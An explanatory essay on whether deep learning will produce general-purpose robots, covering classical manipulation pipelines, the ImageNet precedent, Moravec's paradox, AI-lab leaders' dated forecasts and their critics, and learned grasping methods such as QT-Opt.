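# Deep learning as a route to general-purpose robots: what the large AI labs claimed and why it was disputed

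## What a general-purpose robot must do, and how robots worked before deep learning

A general-purpose robot is one that can do a wide and open-ended range of physical tasks in places that nobody has prepared for it. It could clear a stranger's table, wash up, fold the towels and then do a task its makers never listed. The robot industry, by contrast, grew up around arms and vehicles that followed predetermined trajectories, as the roboticist Hans Moravec described them in *Robots, After All* (2003).

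Deep learning means training neural networks, which are programs with a very large number of adjustable values, on examples until their outputs are right. In the 2010s it transformed image recognition and then language processing. Since about 2016, leaders of the large AI labs have argued that it would do the same for robots, and many roboticists have answered that robots pose a different kind of problem. Most of the dispute concerns manipulation, which means moving and changing objects by contact, as in grasping, pushing, pouring or inserting.

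### A mug on a shelf, stage by stage

Before deep learning, engineers usually built a robot's control software as a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each passes its result to the next. For example, they might have used a pipeline to make an arm with a gripper and a camera put a mug upright on a shelf.

The first step is detection, in which a program works out which pixels of the camera image belong to the mug. If the camera also measures distance, those pixels give the 3D positions of points on the visible part of the mug's surface.

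Then the software estimates the mug's pose, meaning its position and orientation, six numbers in all. When engineers have a 3D model of that exact mug, a program can slide and turn the model until it fits the points. The camera reports coordinates relative to itself and the arm needs them relative to its own base, so the program converts every point:

$$p_{\text{base}} = T_{\text{hand}} \, T_{\text{camera}} \, p_{\text{camera}}$$

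$T_{\text{camera}}$ is the camera's place on the hand, which engineers measure beforehand in a step called calibration. $T_{\text{hand}}$ is the hand's place relative to the base, which the software computes from the joint angles.

Planning comes next, and it has to settle where the mug should end up as well as how the arm gets it there. Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *kPAM*, worked this out for mugs. Their software marks two points on the mug, the centre of its bottom and the centre of its top, and searches for a rigid motion $T$ (a shift plus a rotation $R$) that puts the bottom on the target spot, $T p_{\text{bottom}} = p_{\text{target}}$, while making

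$$\left(1 - \langle u, R v \rangle\right)^2$$

as small as possible. Here $v$ is the direction from the mug's bottom to its top and $u$ points straight up, so the expression reaches zero when the mug stands upright. A planner then chooses a grip and looks for a sequence of joint angles that takes the gripper to the mug and the mug to the shelf without hitting anything.

The last step is controlling the motors. Many times a second, a controller compares the measured joint angles with the planned ones and corrects the force. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found existing open-source controllers too inaccurate for *TiPToP*, a recent version of the pipeline, so they wrote one that kept the gripper within 5 millimetres of its planned path.

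Such a chain can work very well. Manuelli and colleagues' robot failed twice in 118 attempts to stand mugs on a shelf, and it handled mugs it had not seen before. Its detection stages were already neural networks, trained on 117 scenes that took under four hours to label, but its planning was still classical.

### The factory cell and the kitchen

In a factory, engineers remove most of the uncertainty before the robot moves. The same part arrives in the same fixture, under the same lighting, at a measured position. The robot then needs very little detection or pose estimation, and the arm can repeat one good path all day. In *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge*, Correll, Bekris and colleagues (2016) observed that industry mostly deals with difficulty this way, by structuring the environment or tailoring parts to the robot. They added that the approach does not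 extend to the problems robotics research is about.

A kitchen has none of these advantages. Nobody has a 3D model of a chipped old mug. If it stands behind a saucepan, the camera records only one side of it, and the software has to guess the rest. Six numbers can't describe the pose of a tea towel, because it changes shape whenever anything touches it. Calibration also drifts. If the camera points one degree away from where the software assumes, a mug 60 centimetres away appears about a centimetre from its true place. The planned motion $T$ is correct only for a rigid object in a tight grip, so if the mug turns between the fingers, every later step is wrong.

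The Amazon Picking Challenge of 2015 tested robots in conditions halfway between these two settings. Teams knew all 25 products in advance, the shelf stood in a known place, and the bins were lightly filled. Each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 items. The 26 teams' robots picked 36 correct items in total, and about half the teams scored nothing. The best robot picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person doing a harder version of the job picks roughly 400 an hour.

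The failures mostly had mundane causes. A rubber duck sometimes came in a plastic bag and sometimes didn't, which greatly affected perception. Most sensors had trouble with a pencil cup made of black wire mesh. One team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the hall's lights, and another team's run failed when the planner chose a path that wound the vacuum hose around the arm. Results still improved within a year. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the 2016 champion picked 9 of 12 items, and that the average picking score of the top ten teams rose 38% even though the bins were fuller.

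The 2015 winner, from the Technische Universität Berlin, steered its robot by continuous feedback from camera, pressure and force sensors, without motion planning. When Correll and colleagues asked teams what they would change, the most common answer was to use more reactive control of this kind. So part of the trouble was that robots planned a movement once and then carried it out without sensor feedback, which engineers can fix without a neural network.

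Pipelines with better components still fail at individual stages. Shen and colleagues combined large pretrained networks for depth, detection and grasping with a classical planner. Of the 55 failures in their 173 trials, 31 came from grasping, 13 from wrong object shapes, 6 from detection and 5 from planning. By default, their software wraps the visible points in a shape without hollows, which suits a box but misrepresents a banana. In simulation, the robot failed to put a banana into a bin in all ten attempts. The system also observes the scene only once, before the robot moves, so it cannot retry a slipped grasp. In *FOCI Policy* (2026), by contrast, 54% of 26 failures came from pose estimation, and those errors carried directly into the robot's motion. *Reactive Correction of Object Placement Errors for Robotic Arrangement Tasks* (2023) also describes errors passing from one stage to the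 next, often starting with poor light or an object that hides part of another.

The pipeline can still outperform a trained network, though. Shen and colleagues compared theirs with a network trained on 350 hours of human demonstrations. In 165 trials, the pipeline succeeded 98 times and the network 55. An outside team ran 75 of those trials on its own robot, where the pipeline succeeded 42 times and the network 27. The pipeline did best on subtle instructions and tasks with several steps, but the network did better when a grasp slipped and the robot had to try again.

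### What learning would change

In robotics, a policy is the program or network that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. For the mug, its inputs are the camera image and the joint angles, and its output is the next motor command. Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, write it as $\pi(u_t \mid o_t)$, the probability of each action $u$ given the observation $o$ at time $t$. By this definition, the whole pipeline above is a policy, and so is a single neural network that does the same job.

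In the pipeline, an engineer chose to describe the mug by the centre of its bottom and the centre of its top. A neural network instead forms its own internal description of the image during training. This learned representation might track the rim, the handle, or some pattern that no engineer would have picked. In end-to-end learning, engineers train one network to turn sensor input into motor commands, with no separately built stages in between. The visual part of the network therefore learns from whether the mug gets to the shelf, whereas a separate vision module learns only to measure positions.

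Levine and colleagues tested whether this makes a difference. When they trained the vision part separately to locate a target, it was accurate to about a centimetre. A policy built on top of it never got a block into a shape-sorting cube, which has a tolerance of a few millimetres. The policy trained end to end succeeded in 26 of 27 attempts.

The two main ways to train a robot's network are reinforcement learning and imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error. For example, it tries to place a mug, software scores the attempt by the mug's remaining distance from the target spot, and training makes the better-scoring movements more likely. In imitation learning, a person first performs the task, often by steering the arm remotely (teleoperation), and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Imitation learning has a known weakness, which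 Levine and colleagues describe as a problem with supervised training in general. A small mistake puts the robot in a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make a larger one.

Researchers usually report the result as a success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task under stated test conditions. Manuelli and colleagues' robot placed mugs successfully in 116 of 118 attempts, a 98% success rate for that robot with mugs and that shelf. Sartor and Thompson (2024) used success rate to survey 327 papers in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* because it was the field's most common measure.

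### The lesson from image recognition

The optimists took as their model the ImageNet challenge, a contest that began in 2010. It gave research groups about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and scored their programs on images held back from training. A program could offer five labels per picture, and the top-5 error was the share of pictures for which none of the five was right.

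The early ImageNet winners worked much like the robot pipeline. Engineers designed features, such as SIFT, a numerical summary of the edges around a point in the image. Further hand-designed steps compressed these features, and only the final classifier learned from data. These systems won with error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto trained a network with 60 million adjustable values directly on the colours of the pixels. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which still used designed features. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 a turning point, and by 2013 the vast majority of entries used such networks. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's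 error rate at about 5%.

If learned features beat years of engineering at recognising a mug, they might also replace the hand-built stages that locate it, plan the reach and move the arm. But the contest left out much of what makes robotics hard. It provided more than a million labelled images, whereas Levine and colleagues noted that real-world robot data is scarce and that nobody supplies the right motor command for each moment. A robot's clumsy push also changes the situation it faces next, which doesn't happen when a network mislabels a photograph. Many recognition networks discard information about where an object is in the image, which a robot needs.

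Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues argued in *The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (2018) that robots raise questions that vision and machine-learning researchers typically do not address. Co-author Pieter Abbeel had also worked on the end-to-end experiments of 2015, so the two sides of this dispute overlapped.

### Moravec's paradox

A long-standing reason for doubt about general-purpose robots is Moravec's paradox, the observation that it is comparatively easy to make computers match adults at tasks like checkers or intelligence tests, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. In the 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, Moravec gave chess as the example. Carnegie Mellon University had computers that played at grandmaster level, but the only robots available to find and move the pieces were complex and unreliable. Moravec's explanation was that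 animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while people have been reasoning abstractly for perhaps a hundred thousand, so seeing and moving feel effortless even though they are more intricate. Moravec also listed neural nets among the fads of the 1980s, each of which "produces some simple showcase demonstrations, then bogs down on real problems".

In *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, an essay on the optimists' case, the machine-learning researcher Lambert (2023) points out that Moravec's paradox rests on observation and has no theory behind it. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that nobody has tested it and that it looks true partly because researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made it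 much easier for machines around 2012. Narayanan concludes that the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who relies on robotics staying difficult.

That objection is strong against using the paradox as a forecast, but it does not help with particular obstacles, such as scarce data or a mug that slips. Moravec never thought the gap was permanent. He attributed much of it to weak computers in his essays, and in 2003 he expected broadly competent "universal robots", programmable for almost any simple chore, perhaps by 2020.

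### Four claims

The optimists' argument is really four claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. Networks can replace engineered perception (the perception claim). A network can find the mug and whatever else matters about it from raw images, without a stored model of that mug. Manuelli and colleagues' result supports this much, and many sceptics would grant it.

2. Networks can also produce the movements (the movement claim). Here the planner and the hand-written rules for grasping go as well. Levine and colleagues showed it for four tasks, each of which needed its own training. Shen and colleagues accept learned perception and keep the planner.

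3. More data or experience brings generality (the generality claim). A network that has practised enough tasks in enough places should cope with a new kitchen and a new job. Sartor and Thompson report that researchers hope large models of this sort will resolve Moravec's paradox. Lambert's worry is that nobody can scrape robot data from the web as one scrapes text, so somebody has to build it.

4. Generality can be made reliable (the reliability claim). Reliability is how long a robot keeps working, across changing conditions, before it fails and needs help. It is a harder test than a success rate, because a household chore strings many steps together and the chances of failure accumulate. Moravec, who co-founded a company to sell self-navigating robots, found that customers routinely rejected transport and security robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or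 rolled over someone's foot. After six months of good work, they treated a failure like an employee's sick day.

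## What leaders of the large AI labs said about robots, 2016 to 2026

On 20 June 2016, OpenAI, then a research lab about six months old, published a list of technical goals signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk (OpenAI, 2016). Goal 2 was to build a household robot. They planned to buy a robot rather than make one, and to get it to do "basic housework". They wrote that techniques already existed for specific tasks, but they believed that "learning algorithms can eventually be made reliable enough to create a general-purpose robot".

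With that sentence the four founders committed themselves to both the generality claim and the reliability claim. They set no deadline. To meet the goal, a shop-bought robot would have to do ordinary housework in homes it had not seen, without a person steering it or stepping in when it failed. Ten years later, no robot does this. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of the MIT Technology Review article *AI breakthroughs in robotics won't change your life any time soon* (8 October 2026), the 1X Neo, a $20,000 home robot, still needs a remote operator for most tasks.

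OpenAI's founders also called robotics a good testbed for AI in general, and hoped each project would produce learning algorithms that worked elsewhere. A lab that uses robots as a testbed can drop them if it finds a better one, and OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, it did so because it thought it could reach general AI faster without robots.

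Altman described the episode to Bill Gates on a podcast in early 2024. "We started robots too early," he said, complaining of "bad simulators and breaking tendons" (Fortune, 2024). He added that OpenAI had needed intelligence first. He conceded a mistake in timing but withdrew none of the four claims. The expected order also changed, as a capable general-purpose AI model would now come first and the robot would inherit its abilities.

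### Jeff Dean's forecasts for Google

Over six years, Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division and later became chief scientist, made a bolder case for robots each time. At Google's I/O developer conference in May 2019, he mostly reported results. Google's systems had improved from a 65% success rate at grasping unfamiliar objects in 2015 to 96% in 2018. Another system had learned to pour from a can by watching people. VentureBeat reported Dean as saying that it poured as well as an average eight-year-old after 15 trials and 15 minutes of training.

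These results are relevant to the claims about perception and movement, but only for individual skills. The comparison with an eight-year-old holds only for pouring, since a child that age can also find the can, open it and wipe up spills. Dean did not say when robots would have broader abilities.

Three years later, Dean made a broader claim in *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), an essay for the journal *Daedalus*. "The physical world is messy, full of unexpected obstacles, slips, and breakages," he wrote. He argued that robots did well in factories but badly in kitchens and offices and on roads because anyone who programs a robot by hand has to anticipate every situation it might meet. Machine learning, by contrast, "efficiently trains robots to operate effectively in real-world environments", and he presented this as already happening.

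That claim was too strong for 2022. The essay's examples were research techniques for navigating long distances, following spoken or written instructions, and imitating a demonstration without prior practice. The part about roads has held up best. By the time of Dean's 2019 talk, Waymo, the driving company owned by Google's parent, had already carried more than 1,000 paying customers in Phoenix, though with safety drivers in the cars. But a car does one job and is meant to avoid touching anything. For robots to work in kitchens and offices, the claim about generality had to be true, and the robots also had to be able to handle objects.

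Dean made his only forecast with a time limit in an onstage conversation at AI Ascent, an event run by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He said robots in messy places like the room he was sitting in "kind of don't quite work today", but in the next "year or two" they would start to be able to do "20 useful things in this room". The transcript, Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, is dated 2025, with no month. Dean mentions an announcement Google had just made at its Cloud Next conference that April, so he was speaking in the spring. His window runs from spring 2026 to spring 2027, and most of it has passed.

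He then described how robots would become more general through use. Companies would sell robots that did those 20 things, the robots would learn from experience, and engineers would build a machine that cost a tenth as much and could do a thousand.

A fair test of the first step would put one robot in a meeting room that its makers had not prepared and have people there ask it to do 20 different jobs. Dean did not say how often it should succeed, which matters because a robot that managed each job nine times in ten would complete all 20 in a row only about 12% of the time. On the evidence in *Media Monitor*, products fall well short of even the looser reading. Humanoids deployed by the American company Agility Robotics handle simple tasks such as moving bins, and the most advanced learned systems are highly likely to fail at anything outside their training data.

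*Google and Boston Dynamics teams team up* reports that Google DeepMind, Google's other AI organisation, has a contract with the robot maker Boston Dynamics to run its Gemini models on the company's robots, including Atlas, a humanoid (a robot shaped roughly like a person). The two plan to test Atlas in factories belonging to Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics. The agreement shows that both companies think the idea is worth trying. It sets no performance level or deadline, so unlike Dean's remark it makes no prediction that could turn out wrong.

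### Altman's return to robots

During 2026 Altman went from regretting OpenAI's early start on robots to promising a product. In a podcast interview that summer, he forecast that the general public would take up robots, as it had ChatGPT, within two to three years, according to 龙's Chinese report on the interview, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. In August he told TIME that OpenAI would "definitely" make humanoid robots, according to Mossalgue's *Altman says OpenAI will build humanoids, opening a path beyond software*.

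OpenAI's long-term aim, as quoted by The Decoder, is "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". In the near term, it wants robots to help specialists build infrastructure. The team behind this work grew out of OpenAI's research on simulating the world.

On 13 September 2026, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported Altman's announcement that OpenAI would present a demonstration version of its first humanoid robot in 2027 (*Глава OpenAI анонсировал презентацию человекоподобного робота в 2027 году*, 2026). *OpenAI enters humanoid robot race as Altman teases demo for 2027* (2026) gave the same year in October. Altman also told Fortune's editor that OpenAI would not list on the stock market before 2027, in an interview described in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026).

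The demonstration is the easiest of Altman's robot forecasts to deliver and would tell outsiders the least. A humanoid performing a few tasks on a stage would support the claims about perception and movement, which many sceptics already partly accept. Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to suit the robot, and may be edited to make the robot look faster and more dependable. MIT Technology Review's article added that some demonstrations obscure that a person is steering the robot remotely. OpenAI could make its event much more informative by letting visitors choose the tasks and by publishing every attempt.

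Altman's forecast of a ChatGPT-like moment is stronger, and Newman supplies a usable test for it. There is no robot today that ordinary people, or even most people in AI, can get and try. When a few million people can, and they keep using it after the first week, Altman will have been right about generality and largely right about reliability.

Altman's plan also departs from the 2016 list, in which the founders specified a robot that OpenAI would not manufacture. Parvez (2026) reported in *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* that the company now means to build the body itself, although Altman says the "brain" is the harder part. According to humanoid.guide's *OpenAI confirms it will build its own humanoid robot*, OpenAI took part in a $675 million funding round for the start-up Figure AI in 2024, but Figure ended their collaboration in February 2025, saying that the robot and its AI had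 to be developed in one integrated effort. The article adds that OpenAI is hiring people to design actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints. OpenAI has not disclosed the design or the first job it has in mind for the robot.

Musk, who signed the 2016 list and has since left OpenAI, has made the longest series of specific promises, all about Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. He has predicted that it could become the biggest product ever made, at a price as low as $20,000, with sales to the public possible by the end of 2027. Tesla missed its 2025 target of about 10,000 units. In January 2026 Musk said that only some of the Optimus robots were working in Tesla's factories, on simple tasks. Selling Optimus to the public would not be enough to prove him right, because 1X already sells a home robot at the same price, and a person controls most of its movements.

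### The supplier's forecasts

eWeek's *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls advanced robotics a multitrillion-dollar market, and names two products Nvidia sells to robot makers, Isaac GR00T and Jetson Thor. Nvidia also sells chips to nearly every large AI lab. It earns money when companies try to build humanoids, whether or not the humanoids work. Huang may be sincere, but Nvidia would lose less from a wrong forecast than a company that has to ship the robot would.

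In March 2025 Huang called the spread of humanoid robots "a few-years-away problem", and he expected factories to adopt them first. This forecast barely depends on robots being general-purpose, because engineers can prepare a factory for them. It depends instead on reliability, since a factory will not keep a machine that stops the line. It also depends on numbers, and few humanoids have shipped so far. *Media Monitor* gives roughly 15,000 shipped worldwide in 2025, nearly 90% of them by Chinese companies. Morgan Stanley's projection for 2050 is almost a billion.

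In January 2026 Huang went much further and claimed that humanoids would match human-level ability within the year. Taken literally, this combines all four claims and sets a deadline at the end of this month. October's bin-moving robots and remotely steered home robots are nowhere near human-level ability. A defender could say that Huang meant only a few chosen skills, but that would be a much more modest forecast, and he would have needed to name the skills in advance.

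### What the critics forecast

Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist, co-founded iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In May 2025, his *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* compared the two booms. That September, his *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* put profitable humanoids more than ten years away, mostly for reasons to do with touch. He has since called the thinking behind Musk's Optimus "pure fantasy", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune. Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and posts a scorecard of them each January, which none of the optimists in this section does.

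Yann LeCun's objection differs because he helped invent deep learning and does not doubt its power. In a conversation with Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich at Davos on 22 January 2026, he said that none of the companies building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful, according to Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026). The Mainstream's *Meta AI scientist warns the humanoid robot industry is entering a bubble* reported that he had said much the same at an MIT symposium while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, and had warned of a bubble.

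LeCun disputes the claim that the labs' current methods will lead to general-purpose robots. He holds that the methods that worked for language do not carry over to robots, however much data is used. He gave no date, and his claim is about what companies know today, so one broadly useful humanoid built with current methods would refute it. By the time of the Davos talk, LeCun had left Meta and was starting a company around a rival approach, so he too has a stake in the answer.

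Some people who build humanoids are just as cautious. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics estimates that robots are ten years from doing useful work in homes. Longreads (2025) quotes two people at Boston Dynamics, Google DeepMind's partner. Marc Theermann, the chief strategy officer, doubted whether "humanoids in the home is a thing in the foreseeable future", and Scott Kuindersma called domestic robots "a very high uncertainty prediction". These views deserve some extra weight because both companies would gain from public excitement about humanoids. They don't deserve too much, because both companies sell to factories and warehouses and would not benefit from a rival's home robot.

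Not all roboticists agree with the critics, though. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among them over whether to collect more data for training humanoids or rely on "good old-fashioned engineering".

The forecasts that have a date attached, from both camps, are these:

| Who and when | Forecast | Falls due | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, January 2026 | Humanoids with human-level ability | End of 2026 | A humanoid that matches an ordinary person across everyday physical tasks |
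| Dean, spring 2025 | Robots start to do 20 useful things in a messy room | Spring 2026 to spring 2027 | One robot, 20 different jobs, an unprepared room |
| Altman, September 2026 | First OpenAI humanoid demonstration | End of 2027 | The event itself |
| Musk, 2026 | Optimus possibly on public sale | End of 2027 | Deliveries to private buyers |
| Huang, March 2025 | Humanoids in wide use, factories first | "A few years", so about 2028 | Large fleets that customers keep paying for |
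| Altman, mid-2026 | A ChatGPT-like moment for robots | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Mass use by the public |
| Brooks, September 2025 | No profitable humanoids for over ten years | After September 2035 | A maker or user of humanoids turning a profit on them earlier |
| Hurst, 2026 | Useful work in homes after ten years | About 2036 | Home robots that work without a remote operator |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. OpenAI could give an impressive demonstration in 2027, and laboratory robots could do Dean's 20 tasks a little later than he forecast, while Brooks remained right about profit into the 2030s. Brooks's forecast is much harder to reconcile with Altman's ChatGPT-like moment, but both could come true for a while if millions of people used robots that their makers sold at a loss.

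### Always about a decade away

People were forecasting the arrival of general-purpose robots long before the AI labs existed. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), written through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, collects published predictions of when household or general-purpose robots would arrive. The predictions come from researchers, industry and government, and the press and analysts. The paper plots each predicted date against the year of the prediction, under a heading that robotics is always about a decade away.

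A Wall Street analyst quoted by TIME in 1983 thought personal robots would need another ten years to find a real market. In 2003 Moravec hoped for universal robots by 2020, and in 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that by 2020 "every Korean household will have a robot". Bhamidipaty and colleagues think that people mostly made such forecasts in good faith, but that the public now distrusts them because so many have proved wrong.

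Westinghouse demonstrated a humanoid called Elektro in the 1930s, Japan had WABOT-1 in the 1970s, and Honda's ASIMO was famous until the company discontinued it in 2018. None led to a general-purpose product, which is one more reason to expect little from a 2027 demonstration by itself.

The forecasters were partly right if "robot" includes single-purpose machines, which arrived more or less on schedule, unlike general-purpose robots. According to Scientific American, there are millions of robots on factory floors, and consumers buy tens of millions each year to vacuum rugs and mow lawns. A Korean household with a robot vacuum cleaner fits the minister's words, though most people would have pictured something else.

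This record should lower confidence in the next date less than it first seems to. Until a technology arrives, every forecast of its arrival that has fallen due is wrong by definition. Because that would be true whether general-purpose robots were coming next year or in 2100, the failure of the old dates is weak evidence. The length of the wait is more informative, as is the way the predicted date kept moving back. If forecasters in 1983 and today give roughly the same ten years, the figure probably reflects what feels far enough off to be plausible and near enough to be interesting.

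The wait can be turned into a rough number with the rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance of bringing the robot, and that beforehand every value of that chance is equally likely. After $n$ years without success, the probability that it arrives within the next $m$ years is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

If we count from the 1983 forecast, $n$ is 43, and the probability of arrival within ten years is 10/54, or about 19%. If we count from OpenAI's 2016 list, $n$ is 10, and the probability is 10/21, or about 48%.

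The formula is crude because it assumes that every year has the same chance, which nobody in the dispute believes. Its two answers are still useful to compare, because they differ only in the choice of starting year. People who think deep learning was a new beginning will count from the 2010s and treat the older misses as forecasts about a different technology. People who think the obstacles are hands, contact and dependability will see no reason to restart the count. Deciding between these views requires evidence about the methods, because the old dates cannot settle the question.

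The plot's history offers some evidence of a new beginning. Bhamidipaty and colleagues modelled it on Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 plot of predictions about AI. A reader in 2012 could easily have concluded that AI was always a few decades off and stopped paying attention. ChatGPT, released ten years later, was far more capable than a reader of that plot would have expected, though it was not the human-level machine that most of the forecasters had meant.

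Goal 3 on OpenAI's 2016 list was an agent that could carry on a conversation, fully understand a document and follow complex instructions. The founders admitted that no promising algorithms existed for any of this, while for robots they thought there were at least techniques for specific tasks. Of the two goals, AI labs have met the language one. This is evidence against the claim that a missing method means a long wait. It is equally evidence against the idea that robots would simply follow, since the same decade of learning algorithms and growing computers advanced machine conversation much more than robot housework.

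Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that technologists have been predicting a turning point for robotics since the surge in language models in late 2022. Their own imagined scene of humanoids carrying meals and laundry around a care home is set in 2036, again ten years away. Bhamidipaty and colleagues think mounting evidence suggests the robots are coming, despite the missed predictions on their plot. They point to networks trained to control robots, which have begun to cope with unfamiliar settings, and to general-purpose AI models not built for robots, which have recently beaten some of those networks at manipulation. They add that this does not mean every kitchen will soon have a humanoid.

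Dean's own early optimism about neural networks proved right, but he badly misjudged the date. As an undergraduate in 1990 he was convinced that they only needed more computing power, and he wrote a thesis on training them with 64 processors instead of one. He later estimated that they had needed about a million times more computing power, roughly 16,000 times the increase he had planned for, and computers did not begin to supply it until about 2008.

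## Learning to see and grasp from raw images

Picking up loose objects was the first skill on which a large AI lab tested learning from raw images with hundreds of thousands of robot attempts. The figures that Dean presented in 2019 also came from this skill. A pipeline finds an object's shape and position and then plans a grip. The learned systems skip both steps and use a network trained to judge possible movements directly from the images.

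The network has two inputs, a camera image and a motion the gripper could make, such as 4 centimetres left, 10 down and a 30-degree turn. Its output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of ending up with an object in the gripper. Researchers write this as $Q(s,a)$, where $s$ is the state (mainly the image) and $a$ is the action. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate:

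$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

A robot arm can make too many motions to score them all, so the software searches for a good one. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) draws 64 random motions, keeps the six with the best scores, and draws 64 more from the region around those six. The robot makes the best-scoring motion, takes a new picture and searches again. If the object has rolled away, the new picture shows this and the scores change.

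The software never computes the mug's pose. It also doesn't need a precisely calibrated camera, because the gripper appears in the picture and the robot can correct its course as it approaches.

### Robots that mark their own attempts

In the end-to-end experiments of 2015, networks had already learned to go from pixels to motor commands, in two stages. First, simple controllers that were given the target's exact position during training learned each task by trial and error. Then a network with 92,000 adjustable values learned to reproduce their movements from the camera image and the arm's joint readings alone. The four tasks were hanging up a coat hanger, putting a block into a shape-sorting cube, fitting a toy hammer's claw under a nail and screwing a cap onto a bottle.

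In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) argued that a large network trained on a few hundred grasp attempts was bound to overfit, meaning that it would fit its training examples but fail on new objects. They also doubted that people could label enough examples by hand. A person marks a cup's handle as the place to hold it, but a gripper could lift the cup in many other ways, so the network can't learn from an unmarked spot whether a grasp there would fail.

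They instead had the robot learn by trial and error. A two-armed Baxter robot at Carnegie Mellon University tried random points and angles on a cluttered table, lifted anything it caught by 20 centimetres, and used force sensors in its gripper to record whether the grasp had succeeded. Over 700 hours it made about 50,000 attempts on 150 objects. Only 8% of the random attempts worked. When a partly trained network picked the attempts, the rate rose to 38%, and the new failures were more useful for training because they were grasps the network had wrongly rated as good. The finished system succeeded with 66% of its grasps on new objects. It chose each grasp from a single look and used no further visual feedback while carrying it out.

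Google scaled this up in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016), running between 6 and 14 robot arms for two months and collecting about 800,000 grasp attempts. Each arm had a two-finger gripper, an over-the-shoulder colour camera and a metal bin of household and office items between 4 and 20 centimetres long. People only swapped the objects and switched the machines on.

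The robots labelled the data in two ways. If the fingers had not closed completely, the software counted the grasp as a success. That test missed thin objects, so the robot also photographed the bin, dropped whatever it was holding and photographed the bin again. If the two pictures differed, it had been holding something.

When each object was returned to the bin after a grasp, the robot failed in 20 of 100 attempts on new objects. A hand-engineered system failed in 35, and a version of the network that looked only once failed in 43. The hand-engineered system failed partly because its depth camera, about a metre from the table, could not detect small, flat objects. Levine and colleagues acknowledged that many practical systems avoid this problem by mounting the camera on the wrist. The comparison with the look-once version is cleaner because it and the full system used the same network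 design and training data. It supports the view of many teams after the Amazon Picking Challenge that reacting to sensor feedback is important.

Levine and colleagues also retrained the network on subsets of the data. When the robots emptied a bin without putting anything back, they failed in 47.5% of attempts with the first eighth of the data, 25% with the first half and 17.5% with all of it. Within one skill, this was early support for the generality claim. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quantity, though, because the later attempts were also longer and more often successful.

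### QT-Opt

The 2016 network scored only complete plans of the form "move there, then close". Engineers had written rules for the rest of the robot's behaviour, including one that closed the gripper when staying put scored at least 90% as well as the best available motion. Training did not reward preparatory moves, such as pushing a block away from its neighbours to make room for the fingers.

QT-Opt, a reinforcement learning method, made opening the gripper, closing it and ending the attempt into actions with scores of their own. A push earns nothing when it happens, so the training has to pass credit back from the eventual lift. It does this by comparing each estimate with a target built from the next moment's best estimate:

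$$Q_T(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$$

$$V(s') = \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_i}\left(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\bar\theta_1}(s',a')\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after the action, and $r$ is the reward: 1 if the attempt ends with an object held above a set height, 0 if it ends without one, and −0.05 for each earlier step, to discourage dawdling. The discount $\gamma$ is a little below 1. $\bar\theta_1$ and $\bar\theta_2$ are two older copies of the network's adjustable values. Using the lower of their two estimates guards against a network that learns from its own over-optimism. Training then changes the current values $\theta$ to shrink the average gap $D$ (a measure called cross-entropy) between estimate and target:

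$$\mathcal{E}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[D\left(Q_\theta(s,a),\, Q_T(s,a,s')\right)\right]$$

Suppose the gripper hovers over a mug and moves down. The reward for that step is −0.05. If the best next action, closing the fingers, scores 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.67. If the network had scored the downward move at 0.5, training raises that score toward 0.67. Over millions of steps, the value of a successful lift spreads back to the moves that made it possible.

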